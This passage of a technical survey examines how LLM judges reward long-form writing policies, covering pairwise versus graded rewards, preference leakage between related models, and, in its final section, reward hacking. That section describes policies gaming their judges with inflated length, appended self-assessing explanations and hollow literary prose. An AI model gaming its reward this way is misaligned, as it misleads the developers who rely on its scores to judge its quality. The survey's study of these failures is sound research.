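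Tournament-GRPO, from May 2026, reports the largest gain, about 23 points. Its policy, whose task included searching the web, rose from a score of only 32 to 55.09. The final score is the best of ten tournament settings after two passes through the training data. Training by comparing all pairs of drafts reached 50.57, so most of the gain doesn't depend on tournaments. The strongest alternative used grades instead of comparisons and scored 50.71, which is 4.38 points behind the best tournament. Yang and colleagues claim a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest alternative, but they measure it against comparing all pairs.

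Qwen2.5-72B supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so Yang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, score the policies from the end of the first pass. It gave the untrained model 14.12, the all-pairs model 35.50 and four tournament models between 38.64 and 43.06. The improvement therefore also appears with a judge that was not used in training, although both judges belong to the Qwen family. The best setting depended on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B scored three repeated tournaments well above four, whereas Qwen3-30B-A3B scored four above three (43.06 against 38.71).

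The gain was much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark. The untrained model scored 47.26, the all-pairs model 51.69 and the best tournament model 52.54. Some of the 23-point gain on DeepResearch Bench may therefore reflect skills that matter mainly for web research reports.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a much larger policy, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that continues a story from character profiles, the earlier plot and an outline. Its generative reward model learned partly from more than 4,000 story pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, and it agreed with human judgments 68% of the time. The paper reports that the trained model's stories were better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the policy had trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text before reinforcement learning, so the comparison with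 Gemini does not isolate the effect of the judge.

### A contrast with several reward models

LongWriter-Zero shows how much a policy can gain without pairwise rewards. Wu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with their three rewards for length, writing quality and format. During training they tested it on Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests. Qwen2.5-72B compared the policy's answers with those of six other models. The team converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of the time.

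With the three rewards alone, the policy's rating rose from 200 to between 600 and 700. A second policy, prompted to plan at length before writing, reached about 1,200. Planning therefore added roughly as much as the first policy's whole training run, which is another reason not to credit a system's entire gain to its reward judge. A third policy was also trained on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and academic papers before reinforcement learning. It started above 1,000 and reached about 1,400, which corresponds to winning nearly 80% of comparisons with strong models such as DeepSeek-R1.

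In tests by Lei and colleagues, LongWriter-Zero averaged 76.65 over the three benchmarks, almost eight points below their 7-billion-parameter policy. But their SFT model scored 82.17 without any reinforcement learning, so most of the gap cannot come from the choice between pairwise rewards and several reward models. The LongBench-Write scores also didn't count whether a text reached the requested length, which LongWriter-Zero had been specifically trained to control.

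Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o scored 83.42 on WritingBench in the tests by Lei and colleagues, 81.6 in those by Wu and colleagues and 75.46 in those by Wei and colleagues. LongWriter-Zero scored 82.92 in the tests by Lei and colleagues and 80.30 in those by Wei and colleagues. The papers may have used different versions of the models, the benchmark or its critic. The gap of about eight points for GPT-4o is larger than most of the gains from training, so it is much safer to compare scores before and after training within the same paper.

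### What human readers preferred

Lei and colleagues also asked annotators to compare texts by the trained models with texts by the best SFT models. The annotators chose the better text for each of 100 instructions drawn from the three benchmarks, and they preferred the trained models' texts more often. Lei and colleagues do not say whether the annotators knew which model had written each text. Knowing this could have influenced their choices.

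A sample of 100 comparisons can reveal only a large difference. If there are no ties, one model must win at least 61 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If people preferred the trained model's texts 60% of the time, the test would miss the difference more than half the time. The sample is also too small to show whether the trained models improved more at stories than at reports, because it would include only a few dozen texts of each type.

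Jia and colleagues give more detail. On 166 test cases, people compared Writing-R1 with the SFT model it started from, and with a version of the SFT model that had trained with an ordinary reward model and GRPO:

| Compared with | Writing-R1 better | About the same | Writing-R1 worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SFT model | 47 | 106 | 13 |
| The version trained with an ordinary reward model | 28 | 120 | 18 |

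The first result is strong evidence that people can see an improvement. They preferred Writing-R1 in 47 of the 60 cases where they had a preference, a split that chance would almost never produce. But in 64% of all cases, they found the texts about equally good, so the extra training usually made no difference that readers noticed.

The second result is weak evidence for the pairwise method. If readers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur nearly one time in five. Jia and colleagues also changed both the reward model and the training algorithm, so even a clear preference would not show which change was responsible.

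WritingBench scores match these human preferences poorly. The version trained with an ordinary reward model scored higher than Writing-R1 (8.77 against 8.68), although readers slightly preferred Writing-R1. Writing-R1 scored only 0.12 points higher than the SFT model, but readers clearly preferred it. Another model in the same study scored 8.87 even though its writing had become largely unreadable.

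### Comparing drafts or grading them

Lei and colleagues tested directly whether a policy learns more from comparisons than from grades. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model once with each kind of reward and measured the results on WritingBench:

| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| A grade for each draft | 84.50 |
| A comparison with a reference text | 86.98 |

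Comparison produced about four times the gain of grading. The 2.5-point difference is far larger than the standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.23, but these again measure only the variation between repeated evaluations.

However, the advantage may come from the comparison, the reference text or both, because the judge that compared texts saw a reference text by Qwen-Plus and the grading judge did not. A judge that has just read a competent story may notice more easily that a draft lacks a proper ending, whether it must choose a winner or give a grade. To separate the two effects, the researchers could add a third condition in which the judge grades the draft with the reference text in view. They could also have the judge grade both texts separately and use the difference as the reward.

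The distinction matters mainly to someone who wants to know whether a cheaper grading method could work as well. A developer who only wants to copy the method gets both from pairwise comparison with a prepared reference.

Yang and colleagues compared pairwise and grade-based rewards without using prepared reference texts. After the first pass through the training data, their all-pairs method scored 46.25 on DeepResearch Bench, while five grade-based methods scored between 35.95 and 42.79. After the second pass, the all-pairs method had risen to 50.57. Four of the grade-based methods were still below 42, including one that had fallen from 38.60 to 32.14.

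The fifth, GDPO, had caught up with all pairs at 50.71. It is a variant of GRPO that normalises several rewards separately before combining them, so that a reward with widely spread scores does not dominate the others. This suggests that grades can train a model well if the program converts them carefully. The tie is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run, and the other judge scored GDPO slightly below all pairs after the first pass (33.53 against 35.50). But grading was much faster, taking an average of 11.5 hours for the first pass, compared with 89 for all pairs.

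Comparison therefore seems more dependable, though it requires more resources. The 2.5-point gap in Writing-RL is probably not a good estimate of comparison's advantage over a well-designed grading method.

### Effects outside writing

A model can improve at one task and get worse at others, so Lei and colleagues ran three more tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In MT-Bench, a judge grades answers in general conversations from 1 to 10. LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about very long documents.

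| Model | Stage | MMLU | MT-Bench | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training on writing | 71.85 | 7.21 | 29.6 |
| | After SFT | 69.66 | 7.34 | 27.6 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 69.75 | 7.62 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training on writing | 66.03 | 6.16 | 30.2 |
| | After SFT | 64.98 | 6.42 | 28.4 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 65.02 | 6.29 | 32.8 |

SFT lowered the models' MMLU scores by one to two points, and reinforcement learning neither lowered them further nor restored them. On MT-Bench, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's score and lowered the Llama model's. These results show no sign that training with a judge damages general ability.

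Reinforcement learning also raised scores on LongBench v2, by 4.2 points for Qwen and 4.4 for Llama. These gains are more surprising because the training instructions averaged fewer than 1,000 tokens, while the documents in this test run from 8,000 to more than 2 million. Lei and colleagues suggest that a model must keep track of what it has already written to produce a coherent long text, and that this skill carries over to reading.

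LongBench v2 has 503 questions, so a gain of 4.2 points means about 21 more correct answers. A score near 30% has a standard error of about two points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly three. Chance could explain the gain in either model alone. It is a less likely explanation given that both models gained and that four other training runs by Lei and colleagues scored between 31.0 and 32.2. But these results are not fully independent, because every model answered the same questions. About half of the gain also just recovers points lost during SFT, and the improvement over the models before any training on writing is 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama.

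The training also probably did not make the models better at reading very long documents. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. After training, the Qwen model scored 25.7% on the medium-length documents and 26.5% on the longest, about the same as guessing. On the shortest documents, it rose from 35.0% to 42.1%. The Llama model improved on the short and medium groups but stayed at 24.1% on the longest. Both models could process only about 32,000 tokens, so they answered many questions without the whole document.

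The models may instead have learned to reason more carefully about the text they could read. The Llama model's answers averaged 185 tokens before training on writing, 790 after SFT and 895 after reinforcement learning. Length alone can't explain the improvement, because the SFT model also wrote long answers and scored lower. In one example, the model trained with reinforcement learning checks the order of events in a story and corrects itself, while the SFT model concludes that the question must contain a mistake.

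Pairwise comparison does not appear to be necessary for this effect. One of the four other runs, which rewarded the policy with grades, scored 31.6, almost the same as the 31.8 for pairwise rewards. Continuing with SFT on the reinforcement learning data gave only 29.4. If the gain is real, it probably comes from reinforcement learning on the policy's own long drafts, whichever way the judge scores them.

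## Preference leakage between related models

Nearly all the scores that favour judge-trained policies come from language models, many of which are related to one another. In Writing-RL, one Qwen model supplies the rewards and another scores one of the three benchmarks. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that such relationships can greatly inflate a model's scores after SFT. The study used short answers and did not test PPO, so applying its results to a policy that learns to write long texts requires some extrapolation.

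### Leakage and self-preference

Preference leakage begins with a model that writes training texts. A second model, the student, learns to imitate those texts, and a third model judges the student's answers. If the judge is related to the model that wrote the training texts, it may favour features that the student has picked up from them, such as style, formatting or wording. The student's score then exceeds what the quality of its answers justifies. If $y$ is an answer by the student, $S_J$ the score from a related judge, and $S_{J'}$ the score from an unrelated judge that is equally good at recognising quality, leakage means that

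$$\mathbb{E}[S_J(y)] > \mathbb{E}[S_{J'}(y)].$$

For example, GPT-4o might write thousands of stories with short paragraphs and a moral at the end, and a small model might learn to imitate them. If the small model's lighthouse story has the same features, GPT-4o may favour it when judging, even though GPT-4o did not write it.

Self-preference is more direct, because the judge favours its own texts. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and judge the summaries. All three favoured their own. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. This suggests that models favour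 their own texts partly because they recognise them, though the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may write better than its rivals. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model can be right to prefer its own text every time, and that early studies did not separate this from bias. Preference leakage is hard to measure for the same reason, since a student of a strong model may have learned to write well.

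A judge may also favour familiar text without recognising its source. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that language models gave higher ratings than human evaluators did to texts the models found predictable (those with low perplexity), whether or not the models had written them. This could explain preference leakage, because a student that imitates the judge's texts probably writes in a way the judge finds predictable.

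Li and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training texts:

- **Same model.** One model does both jobs.
- **Inheritance.** Developers made one model from the other, either by fine-tuning it further or by training a new model on its outputs.
- **Same family.** The two are different versions or sizes of one product line, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and usually share a basic design and much of their training data.

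### Measuring leakage with two judges

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 both to write training texts and to judge. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the base versions of these student models because instruction tuning might already have included other models' texts. The judges then compared the fine-tuned copies in pairs on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 general questions.

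A judge that favours its own student gives that student a higher win rate than the other judge does. Let $W_{i,j}$ be the share of comparisons that the student of model $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge, and let $\overline{W}_i$ be that student's average win rate over the two judges. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{i,i} - \overline{W}_i}{\overline{W}_i} + \frac{W_{j,j} - \overline{W}_j}{\overline{W}_j}\right).$$

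These are the results for two copies of Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge preferred its own student. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{55.1 - 45.95}{45.95} + \frac{63.2 - 54.05}{54.05}\right) = 18.4\%.$$

When there are no ties and the average win rates are close to 50%, the score nearly equals the gap between the judges, which is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 percentage points here. A score of 20% therefore means that switching judges changes a student's win rate by about 20 points.

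Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores varied greatly from one pair of judges to another. The pairs with Claude come from a supplementary experiment:

| Pair of models that wrote the training texts and judged | Mistral-7B as student | Qwen2.5-14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
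| Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The often-quoted 23.6% comes from one pair of judges and one student, and Gemini may account for most of it. If each judge gave its own student a fixed bonus, the first three results for Mistral would imply a bonus of about 20 points from Gemini, 4 from GPT-4o and −4 from Llama. Human annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions, and their judgments also suggested that Gemini was the most biased of the three and Llama the least. But the results with Claude do not fit fixed bonuses, because its pairing with GPT-4o would imply a bonus of about 7 points and its pairing with Gemini one of about −8. The size of the bias must therefore also depend on the opponent.

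The score can be near zero even if both judges are biased. If GPT-4o and Llama both favoured GPT-4o's student by the same amount, their judgments would agree and the score would be zero. The score also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. When Li and colleagues rewrote them, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

Smaller students generally showed modestly more leakage. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, the leakage score was 26.8% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 23.4% for one with 8 billion. Among Qwen2.5 models, the score was highest at 3 billion parameters (35.4%) and lower at 7 and 14 billion (27.2% and 27.9%). Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur in every text, such as formatting. The policies used in Writing-RL are well within the size range where leakage is large.

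### How close the relationship must be

To test the other relationships, Li and colleagues kept Mistral-7B as the student and used models from OpenAI and Google. The examples in this table come from the OpenAI side:

| Relationship | Who writes the training texts | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new instructions | A student of GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 22.3% |
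| Inheritance, same instructions | A student of GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the final student was trained on an earlier student's answers rather than on texts by GPT-4o itself, yet the leakage was almost as large as in the direct case. A developer could therefore train on texts from a model that seems unrelated to the judge without knowing that this model had learned from the judge. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check for such links.

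The drop to 2.8% for a different series is harder to interpret because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and weaker. A judge that picked winners at random would have a leakage score of zero, and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose almost at random in the tests of circular preferences. A capable judge from a different series in the same family might show more leakage.

Diluting the training texts reduces leakage but does not remove it. Li and colleagues replaced some of the 30,000 answers with answers written by humans or various other models, so that GPT-4o or Gemini had written 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of them. The leakage score rose with that share, and leakage did not disappear below any threshold.

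### What the judges respond to

Recognition does not seem to cause preference leakage, though it may cause self-preference. Li and colleagues told each judge that one of two answers came from a model trained on that judge's texts and asked which one. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The students' answers did differ detectably, since a small classifier based on BERT, an early language model, learned to tell which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%.

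To find out which features mattered, the team had another model rewrite the answers before judging, keeping the content but neutralising the style, format or wording. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after neutralising style, 9.8% after neutralising format and 11.2% after neutralising wording. For Llama and Gemini, neutralising either style or format lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, but neutralising wording hardly changed it. GPT-4o and Llama had almost no leakage to begin with. Each kind of rewriting probably changes more than its target, because the rewriting model also adds its own patterns. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that surface features matter than that any one of them matters most.

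Leakage was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on questions with many good answers, including writing, which is a reason for concern about stories and essays. But the training texts were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the effect on longer texts could be larger or smaller. A 5,000-token story gives a judge more of a familiar style to respond to, but also more plot and argument to assess.

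### From imitation to reinforcement learning

A policy in reinforcement learning learns which texts the judge prefers, without copying the judge's own texts. The closest test by Li and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They first fine-tuned the student on human-written answers. GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the student trained on those choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

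Much of this difference probably arises because the judge selected texts but didn't write any. PPO with a pairwise judge has the same advantage. But DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while PPO keeps collecting verdicts on new drafts. If the judge favours a certain style, the policy can move towards it, win more comparisons and move further, so leakage could be greater under PPO than the DPO result suggests.

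In judge-based writing training, relationships between models can affect the results in three ways, and not all of them raise the scores.

The starting policy may have learned from texts by the reward judge or a related model. The judge then favours the policy's drafts over reference texts by unrelated models, so the reward is too high. As with position bias, this does little harm if it raises every draft's expected reward equally. But if some drafts have more of the familiar style than others, PPO reinforces that style. The final score may also be too high if the evaluation judge has similar preferences. The starting policy's score is similarly inflated, so most of the inflation cancels when researchers measure the gain from training, but not when they compare the trained policy with an unrelated model such as GPT-4o.

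When the reward judge also writes the reference texts, self-preference makes the reward too low instead of too high. The judge favours the reference, so the draft loses comparisons that it should win. This makes training harder but does not inflate the policy's scores afterwards.

The greatest threat to the validity of the reported gains is using an evaluation judge related to the reward judge. Suppose the reward judge tends to pick stories that end with a neat moral, and training makes such endings more common. An evaluation judge with the same preference will inflate the score after training but not the score before it, so the difference will look like progress. Examining the rewards can't reveal this problem because they don't depend on which model does the final scoring.

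The size of this last effect is hard to estimate. In the SFT experiments, moving from the same model to another in the same series cut leakage from 23.6% to 8.9%. If leakage through preferences shrank in the same proportion, the 5.2% for DPO would become about 2%. A two-point difference in win rate would be too small to matter for most purposes, but this is a rough guess, and PPO may have a stronger effect.

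### The models behind Writing-RL

Lei and colleagues say that their evaluation judges are diverse and differ from the reward judge. That is true of the individual models, but the Qwen family appears at almost every stage:

| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Selecting the 12,000 SFT examples | WritingBench critic |
| Writing reference texts | Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and the untrained policy |
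| Writing criteria for grading the reference texts | Qwen-Plus |
| Grading and ordering the reference texts | WritingBench critic |
| Judging drafts | Qwen-Plus |
| Scoring WritingBench | WritingBench critic |
| Policies | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B |

Wu and colleagues made the critic by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 50,000 grading examples, so it has the same base model as the smallest policy and belongs to the same model family as the reward judge. It agreed with human annotators on 83% of pairs, so it is a useful judge. But using it to score WritingBench is a problem because it also helped choose the training data.

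Wu and colleagues first used the critic to select SFT examples, which seems to have caused little score inflation. The critic scored models fine-tuned on the half it had graded higher only 0.03 to 0.04 points out of 10 above models fine-tuned on all 24,000 examples. Wu and colleagues do not say which model wrote the examples, so it is unclear whether the starting policies had learned from a relative of Qwen-Plus.

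The critic's second job may have had a larger effect. Because its grades determine which instructions Lei and colleagues keep, the policy gets the most practice where the critic found it furthest behind the best reference text. In one experiment, Lei and colleagues compared this selection with training on the full dataset:

| Training instructions | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write |
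|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 85.64 | 72.61 | 92.12 |
| 1,200 selected | 87.54 | 73.41 | 91.94 |
| 1,500 selected | 87.23 | 73.19 | 93.06 |

Selection added 1.6 to 1.9 points on WritingBench, where the same critic also gives the scores. It added less than a point on Creative-Writing-Bench, and its effect on LongBench-Write depended on the number of instructions. This pattern could reflect inflated WritingBench scores from using the same critic for selection and scoring. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how much room they leave for improvement, so the pattern does not establish that the scores were inflated.

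Qwen-Plus also judges drafts against reference texts that it wrote itself. There is little sign that self-preference made the policy worse, since training with fixed references by Qwen-Plus gave slightly better results than training with fixed references by DeepSeek-R1.

The best evidence on the reward judge comes from a test in which Lei and colleagues replaced it with DeepSeek-V3:

| Reward judge | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write | Average |
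|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 | 70.24 | 92.56 | 82.17 |
| Qwen-Plus | 87.23 | 73.19 | 93.06 | 84.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.87 | 72.66 | 92.36 | 84.30 |

The gain on WritingBench was 0.64 points larger with rewards from DeepSeek-V3 than with rewards from Qwen-Plus. It should have been smaller if a preference shared by Qwen-Plus and the Qwen-based critic explained the gain. This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of that kind, although it rests on one training run with each judge. DeepSeek-V3 may also have learned from some of the same synthetic texts as Qwen models, and too little is public about their training to rule this out. Lei and colleagues report changing only the reward judge, so the test cannot show whether using the critic to help choose instructions affected the gain.

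Results from other evaluation judges suggest the same thing. Lei and colleagues avoided GPT-4o and Claude as reward judges because benchmarks often use them, which suggests that one or both scored Creative-Writing-Bench and LongBench-Write. Scores on Creative-Writing-Bench rose by 3 to 5 points. If the judge was GPT-4o or Claude, leakage within the Qwen family could not explain that gain. LongBench-Write provides little evidence either way because scores were already close to the maximum.

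The Llama policy provides weaker evidence. It gained about as much on WritingBench as the two Qwen policies, so Qwen judges do not seem to favour drafts merely because a Qwen model wrote them. But the Llama policy was trained on the same SFT examples and with the same reward judge, so it could have learned Qwen-Plus's preferences just as the Qwen policies could.

The human readers, the only evaluators in the study unrelated to any of the models, also preferred the trained models' texts. Their 100 comparisons support the claim that the writing improved, but they can't show whether a 3.5-point gain on WritingBench is inflated, for example from a true gain of 2 points.

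Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in Writing-RL. The critic may have inflated the WritingBench gains somewhat, so the Creative-Writing-Bench results are a safer guide to whether training helped. Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable. When the 14-billion-parameter policy outscores GPT-4o, part of its lead could come from SFT examples in a style that the evaluation judges favour.

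### Reducing leakage

Li and colleagues tested several ways to correct a biased judge, using pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the model whose bias they wanted to measure. Their measure, called error bias, compares the judge's mistakes in the two directions:

$$\frac{\text{wrong verdicts for the target}}{\text{pairs where people preferred the other text}} - \frac{\text{wrong verdicts for the other text}}{\text{pairs where people preferred the target}}.$$

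The target is the text that the judge may favour unfairly. If the judge wrongly chooses the target in 30 of 100 pairs and wrongly chooses the other text in 12 of 100, the error bias is 18 points. A judge that errs equally often in both directions has an error bias of zero, however often it errs.

| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
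| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the prompt or the answers | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar cases and adjusts new verdicts by that amount. Warning the judge about the bias did not help, which is relevant to Writing-RL, whose template relies partly on such warnings against other biases.

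These figures may reflect self-preference at least as much as preference leakage. Li and colleagues say in one place that each pair contained an answer by a student of GPT-4, such as the chatbot Vicuna, and elsewhere that the other answer came from GPT-4 itself. If so, GPT-4 was choosing between its own text and its student's.

Contextual calibration would also be difficult to use during reinforcement learning. It adjusts the judge's probabilities, but the program in Writing-RL reads only the verdict letter. The policy's style also changes during training, so an estimate of the bias from the first drafts would soon be out of date. Calibrating the evaluation judge is more practical because that judge scores the finished policy once.

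Rewriting the drafts is not an obvious solution either. Neutralising style roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini in the earlier experiment, but paraphrasing did not reduce error bias. In creative writing, the judge should also assess style. Removing a story's original style might make the verdict less biased, but the judge would then be assessing a different story.

Choosing unrelated evaluation judges avoids these difficulties, and using several guards against unknown relationships. Using another model from the same family is not enough. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between related models is not independent verification. This weakens the check in Tournament-GRPO, where one Qwen model supplied the rewards and another reevaluated the results.

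*Writer-R1* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for open-ended writing, provides a more convincing check. In addition to the WritingBench critic, people and four large models from different developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot) scored the same texts. All five sources ranked the 8-billion-parameter policy first and both trained policies above the models they started from. They disagreed on a closer comparison, with Zhipu's GLM-5.1 placing the 4-billion-parameter policy slightly below LongWriter-Zero (0.598 against 0.606) and people placing it above (0.708 against 0.684). Large improvements can therefore hold across judges even when the order of closely scored models changes.

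Researchers could also measure leakage under PPO directly, because Lei and colleagues already have one policy trained with Qwen-Plus and another trained with DeepSeek-V3. If both reward judges compared the two policies' texts, the leakage score would show whether each judge favours the policy it trained. For example, if the policy trained with Qwen-Plus won 56% of comparisons when Qwen-Plus judged and 48% when DeepSeek-V3 judged, the leakage score would be about 8%. With the 1,239 tasks in the first version of WritingBench, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, small enough to distinguish this 8-point gap from chance.

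## How the policy learns to exploit the judge

Even a judge unrelated to the policy can give it undeserved wins. Every judge overvalues some features of a text, and reinforcement learning makes those features more common because they win. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the writing doesn't improve. In the most thorough experiment on this problem, a policy with 8 billion parameters scored close to OpenAI's o3 on a creative-writing benchmark by learning to manipulate the judge.

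### How a judge's mistake becomes a habit

Suppose one in a hundred of the policy's lighthouse stories ends with a note explaining how well the story conveys the keeper's loneliness. The judge treats the note as evidence that the story meets the request, so stories with a note win 70% of their comparisons, while stories without one win 50%. PPO raises the probability of every token in a winning draft, including the tokens of the note, so later batches contain slightly more notes. This can happen without the policy knowing anything about the judge or intending to deceive it.

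Let $q$ be the share of drafts with a note and $\Delta$ the increase in win rate that a note brings, here 0.2. The average reward is then $0.5 + \Delta q$. If a single parameter $z$ determined the share through $q = \sigma(z)$, the gradient would be

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,(0.5 + \Delta q) = \Delta\, q(1-q).$$

This is 0.002 when 1% of drafts have a note and 25 times as much, 0.05, when half do. An exploit therefore spreads slowly while it is rare, quickly once it is common, and slowly again when nearly every draft has it. A real policy has billions of parameters, so only the general shape of this curve applies to it.

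Rare exploits also take many drafts to find. If the policy writes a certain phrase once in 100,000 drafts, the phrase will probably never appear in a Writing-RL run, which produces about 12,800 drafts. In a run of a million drafts, it would appear about ten times.

Once nearly all drafts have a note, training does not push the policy to drop it. PPO's value model already predicts the extra wins, so a note no longer gives a draft a positive advantage. But a draft without one loses more often than predicted, so its advantage is negative on average. Dropping the note is also penalized when the judge compares drafts with one another, because a draft without a note loses to the rest.

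Many exploits start from sensible preferences in the judge. Longer reports often contain more information, and a vivid image can improve a dull paragraph. A preference that is right for the texts the judge usually sees may be wrong for those the policy writes after hundreds of updates.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that they could measure true quality throughout training. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to score well with one of the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

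The gold score followed a simple formula. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, then

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain from training, and $\beta$ describes how quickly exploitation cancels it. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 20 to about 106 and raises the best score from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues could keep $\alpha$ the same for reward models of every size and change only $\beta$, so they could predict the peak score from the reward model's size. A better reward model makes the peak later and higher, but the score still falls if training continues past it.

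*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which true quality falls as reward rises. It also cites evidence that quality rises and then falls under DPO, which has no separate reward model. These results don't establish how many updates are safe for a story-writing policy, because the scaling-law coefficients depend on the judge and the task.

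### What exploitation looks like in writing

Two exploits are easy to measure, namely length and appended explanations. Jia and colleagues measured both in three models: one that they trained from Writing-Zero's base model with an ordinary reward model and GRPO, Writing-Zero itself, and their in-house SFT model. These are the averages on an internal set of creative-writing tasks:

| Model | Length of response | Length of explanation | Explanation as a share |
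|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with an ordinary reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Writing-Zero | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| SFT only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

If the response lengths include the explanations, then explanations account for 359 of the 580 extra units in the first policy's responses, and the rest of its text was still 18% longer than Writing-Zero's. The SFT model's responses also contained more explanation than Writing-Zero's, so a policy can also learn to add explanations through imitation, and training with a judge doesn't necessarily increase them.

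The policy trained with the ordinary reward model produced unreadable writing that scored 8.87 on WritingBench but only 2.83 on the team's own test, where Writing-Zero scored 3.84. The WritingBench critic wasn't used in training and still gave this writing a high score, so a separate evaluation judge doesn't always expose an exploit.

Judges can also overrate prose that sounds literary but means little. Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich tested this on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions with bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.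 The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on.

Heilig's work had not been peer reviewed when The Star reported it. He tested one company's models and had them grade short passages, not compare stories. The tests show a flaw that training could exploit, but they don't prove that any policy has learned to write this way. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the work, doubted that people are so different from the models. If people share the weakness, a judge trained on their preferences could learn it from them.

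In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human evaluators found little difference in quality between stories by people and stories by language models. A language model judging the same stories gave every machine-written one a perfect score for originality, creativity and several other qualities. Training on such scores can't make a policy more original, because its stories already get the maximum. A pairwise judge has to pick one story unless it declares a tie, but if it would give both perfect scores, it may pick based on surface features.

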